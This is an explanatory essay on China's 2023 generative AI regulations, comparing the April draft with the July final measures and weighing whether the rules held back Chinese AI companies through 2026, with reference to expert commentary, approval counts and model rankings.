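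He explained the proposal mainly by pointing to corruption. Drug companies had bribed doctors to prescribe their products, and many hospitals depended on selling medicines to stay in business. Whoever controlled an automatic prescribing system could serve the same interests by steering it towards profitable drugs. The draft would also have banned clinics from supplying medicine before a doctor had prescribed it and from compiling prescription statistics for commercial purposes, according to Liang (2023), in *Beijing to ban AI-generated online medical prescriptions*.

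Goldkorn wrote that the health commission's draft rules would add to China's growing body of AI law, alongside the measures for chatbots. The draft had a very different purpose from those measures, because the commission wanted a qualified person to take responsibility for medical decisions. It had nothing to do with political speech, but it did involve another kind of surveillance, since clinics would have to keep audio and video records of consultations for at least three years.

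He also suggested that Beijing's municipal rules could set a precedent for the National Health Commission, but the national authorities had moved first. His own site, The China Project, had covered an earlier national draft in *China proposes ban on telehealth and computer-assisted diagnosis*, which reported that AI would not be allowed to make diagnoses and that medical staff could not profit from the drugs they provided. The commission's trial rules of 2022 then banned AI from generating prescriptions automatically, more than a year before the city published its draft.

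## Did the rules hold back Chinese AI companies?

The rules probably slowed some launches in 2023, and companies still spend time and money complying with them, but the rules did not stop China from producing some of the world's leading AI models. Goldkorn is not known to have commented on the question, and his note on the April 2023 draft only summarised its contents. While he was editor, The China Project published two articles and two Sinica episodes that dealt with the question, all by other people.

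### The case for worry

In The China Project's *ChatGPT and China*, written the week the draft came out, Paul Triolo expected the "political alignment" of chatbots to be the industry's main short-term problem. Engineers working on it would have less time to teach a model to handle images, use software tools or solve problems on its own. A company could try to save effort by training only on text that censors had already cleaned. Triolo thought this was risky because users would still type things censors would have removed, and a model that had never seen such material might answer unpredictably.

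Kendra Schaefer, the analyst whose Twitter thread Goldkorn had quoted in 2021, was more worried about the requirement that training data be accurate. She discussed it with Jeremy Daum and the host, Kaiser Kuo, in an episode of The China Project's podcast on the draft, recorded in late April. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on vast amounts of text from the internet, some of it false or biased. Schaefer concluded that under the draft, Chinese companies could not legally do the same and could not compete with foreign companies that did.

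Daum also called the standard unworkable. He gave the example of a famous painting of a unicorn. The picture is false, since unicorns don't exist, but a copy of it accurately records a real work of art, and the draft gave a company no way to decide whether to keep it. He also found the copyright clause circular, because it banned data that infringed copyright when nobody yet knew whether training a model on a copyrighted work infringed it.

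Schaefer expected many companies to fall back on narrow business products. A carmaker, for instance, could train a model on its own customer records and show regulators where the data came from and what the model was for. Kuo objected that this was like using a shotgun to kill a fly. Daum doubted that AI would stay confined to such products. He said that people wanted the content and that officials tend to enforce China's speech rules when something causes a disturbance, although the threat of punishment also makes people cautious.

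### The case for expecting a retreat

Neither guest expected the draft to survive unchanged. Schaefer said Chinese regulators "like to fail fast and often", meaning that they issue rules early and revise them quickly. She predicted that companies would complain to the CAC, and that people could later guess what the complaints were by comparing the draft with the final rules. Her warning about competition therefore applied to a draft that she thought the CAC might well change.

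Companies did complain, and Sun and Zeng, in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, name Baidu, the phone maker Xiaomi and the AI company SenseTime among those whose comments seem to have influenced the final text. Other parts of the government also gained a say, as the state planning commission and the science ministry were among the agencies that signed the final version with the CAC. The China Project's July 2023 article *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation*, listed on the site under Qiheng Chen's name, described the science ministry as a likely counterweight to the CAC's focus on security and control of information.

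The government also had its own reasons to regulate the industry lightly. Angela Zhang, a law professor then at the University of Hong Kong, points out in *The Promise and Perils of China’s Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that the government invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products. In 2023 it was also trying to revive a weak economy. Zhang argues that the final measures offered the Chinese public little protection and were mainly a signal to the industry that the state wanted it to grow.

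Abiri and Huang (2023) take almost the opposite view in *A Red Flag*, arguing that Chinese regulators chose to slow generative AI down, mainly for domestic political reasons, and that this could give other countries time to think about their own rules. Their argument fits the April draft better than the July text, which dropped or softened several of the clauses most likely to slow companies.

### What changed between the draft and the final text

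The table compares Huang, Toner and colleagues' translation of the draft, *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023), with the final text in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 | Cost to companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and internal use | No stated exemption | Exempt, if the public in mainland China has no access | Lower |
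| Training data | Companies must ensure that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Companies must take "effective measures" to improve these qualities | Much lower |
| Output | Must be true and accurate | Companies must take "effective measures" to make it more accurate and reliable | Much lower |
| Banned content | Filter it, and stop the model from repeating it within three months | Stop and remove it promptly, correct the model and report to the authorities | Lower, apart from the new duty to report |
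| User identity | Users must give their real identity | No such clause, but companies must sign service agreements with registered users | About the same |
| Penalties where other laws set none | Fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, with suspension or termination of the service | Warnings, orders to correct and suspension, with no fine | Slightly lower |
| Security assessment and filing | Every service for the public | Services able to influence opinion or mobilise people | Lower for some services, about the same for chatbots |
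| Political content | Must reflect core socialist values | Companies and users must uphold core socialist values | About the same |

The new wording on data removed the obstacle that had worried Schaefer most. A company can now show what junk data it removed, which samples it checked and what better sources it added. Sun and Zeng describe this as a change from judging results to judging conduct. The final text also banned only information that was "fake and harmful", whereas the draft had banned all false information. Chen took this as an admission that even the best models make things up.

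Chen also thought the words "to the public" were an important addition, but the draft already used them. The final text added an explicit exemption for organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. A carmaker's engineers could now use a design assistant without following the measures, but the company would have to comply if it put the same assistant in an app for drivers.

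The three-month deadline would have forced companies to retrain models, including older versions that customers still used, outside their normal schedule. Chen thought this would be especially hard on developers of open-source models. The final text keeps retraining as one way to correct a model but sets no deadline.

Two of the concessions were smaller than they seem. The real-identity clause disappeared, but the deep synthesis provisions still required users to register under their real names. The draft's fines were also dropped, but the largest was $13,824, according to Teng (2023), a trivial sum for a company like Baidu. The authorities could still suspend a service, which would cost far more, and impose penalties under other laws.

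The final text also dropped the draft's ban on profiling users based on what they typed into a chatbot, which gave companies more freedom and users less protection. China's privacy law still limited what companies could do with the information.

The main remaining burdens came from censorship. Companies were still responsible for what their models produced and had to label images and video. Most public chatbots also had to pass a security assessment before launch. Angela Zhang regards this assessment as effectively a licence, and wrote in 2024 that no other country required one for such services. Lawyers she cites found it stricter and slower than earlier assessments of online services. The burden is probably heaviest for startups, because a small company has to do much of the same testing as Alibaba with far fewer staff.

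By August, Triolo was less worried. Just back from China, he told Kuo in The China Project's *The state of China's generative AI* that people in the industry were calling the final measures "light touch". Many companies were focusing on business products that the measures exempted, such as Huawei's models for mining and weather forecasting. American restrictions on advanced chips concerned them more than the measures did. But he also said companies were holding back general chatbots until they knew what the CAC would accept.

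### How long did approval take?

Baidu presented Ernie Bot on 16 March 2023, five and a half months before opening it to the public. In late April, Schaefer's consultancy was still on the waiting list. The delay before public release is the clearest sign that regulation held back a Chinese chatbot, but the rules may not explain all of it. Reviewers had criticised the early product, which gave Baidu another reason to keep working on it.

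Approvals came quickly. Sun and Zeng cite a report that eleven companies had received approval by 4 September 2023, less than three weeks after the measures took effect. Companies had completed filings for 988 generative AI services by 30 June 2026, according to Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026), and for 1,245 by 31 October, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

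The CAC also lets developers register a product with a local office, instead of filing nationally, if it is built on a model that is already on file. This should save a small company much of the work. These registrations rose 60 percent in the same four months, from 598 to 955.

The CAC granted so many approvals that it was clearly not blocking the industry as a whole. But the totals leave out rejected applications and products that companies abandoned, and they do not show how long applicants waited.

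Apple waited about two years to bring Apple Intelligence to China. It needed Chinese partners, Alibaba and Baidu, because China restricts foreign AI, according to ChinaTechNews's *Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3* (2026). Apple received a first clearance in July 2026 and then needed permits from the industry ministry to put Alibaba's models on its phones. AppleInsider's *Two years later, Apple Intelligence makes its way to China* (2026) gave 4 November as the start of public testing, and China Daily's *Apple AI to intensify competition* (2026) gave December as the expected date of the official launch. Apple planned to leave out the AI version of Siri and limit the text-generation tools.

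This delay shows how much control officials have over a launch, but it is weak evidence that the rules hurt Chinese companies. Chinese phone makers could sell their own AI features for two years without competition from Apple's. Chen had written in 2023 that foreign companies unwilling to accept the content rules might leave the public market to Chinese ones.

### Chinese models since 2025

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, gave the pessimists their first big surprise. In January 2025 it released R1, a model that came close to OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and coding, and let anyone download it. DeepSeek said it had trained the underlying model on Nvidia's H800, a chip that Nvidia had slowed down to comply with American export rules. As Triolo had predicted of Chinese companies in April 2023, DeepSeek used better software to make up for weaker chips.

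Chinese companies were still close to the leaders in AI in late 2026. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot, ranked first among downloadable models on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, as Sebastian Raschka reported in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Alibaba said its new Qwen4-Max rivalled the models of Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026), but did not release it for download. The strongest public models still came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the best downloadable Chinese models were some months behind.

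These are general-purpose models, so companies did not retreat to narrow business tools on the scale Schaefer feared. She had tied that forecast to a data rule that the CAC then softened. Triolo's August forecast that general chatbots would spread once companies understood the rules has held up well. His earlier concern about engineers' time is harder to judge. Chinese models now use tools and handle images despite the time spent on political work, but they might have done so sooner without it.

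### Why success does not mean the rules were free

Chinese companies faced American chip controls and Chinese censorship at the same time, so the remaining gap with American models cannot be blamed on either alone. Triolo expected the chip shortage to matter more as foreign competitors bought each new generation of chips. If he was right, older hardware caused some of the delay that appears to come from regulation.

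The Chinese government also supports AI companies. Schaefer described a national project to connect data centres in eight regions and send AI training jobs to whichever had spare capacity. In the final measures, the government promised shared computing power and public training data. A company that receives such help may do well even if compliance is expensive.

The government's control of information made chatbots more expensive to build, but it also protected Chinese companies from most foreign competition at home. Angela Zhang notes that by February 2023 the authorities had told Tencent and Ant not to offer ChatGPT on their platforms, and that Apple later had to remove about a hundred chatbot apps from its Chinese store.

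Success abroad is an even weaker test of the rules' effect, because the measures do not apply to an American company that downloads a Chinese model and runs it for American customers. American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, have adopted Chinese models because they are cheap and easy to adapt, according to a congressional report covered in The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). They can also change how the models behave. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided. Downloadable American models have helped Chinese developers too, since Alibaba and Baidu were offering Meta's Llama through their cloud services in 2023.

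Tests of mathematics and coding also fail to measure one of the rules' main drawbacks, because a model loses no marks for refusing to discuss Chinese politics. Those refusals leave Chinese users worse off whether or not the company makes money.

Developers could measure part of censorship's effect on a model's performance by training the model with and without the material that censors want removed. Moonshot has published figures for a different kind of filtering. Removing cyberattack material from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). No Chinese company is known to have published a similar comparison for political censorship.
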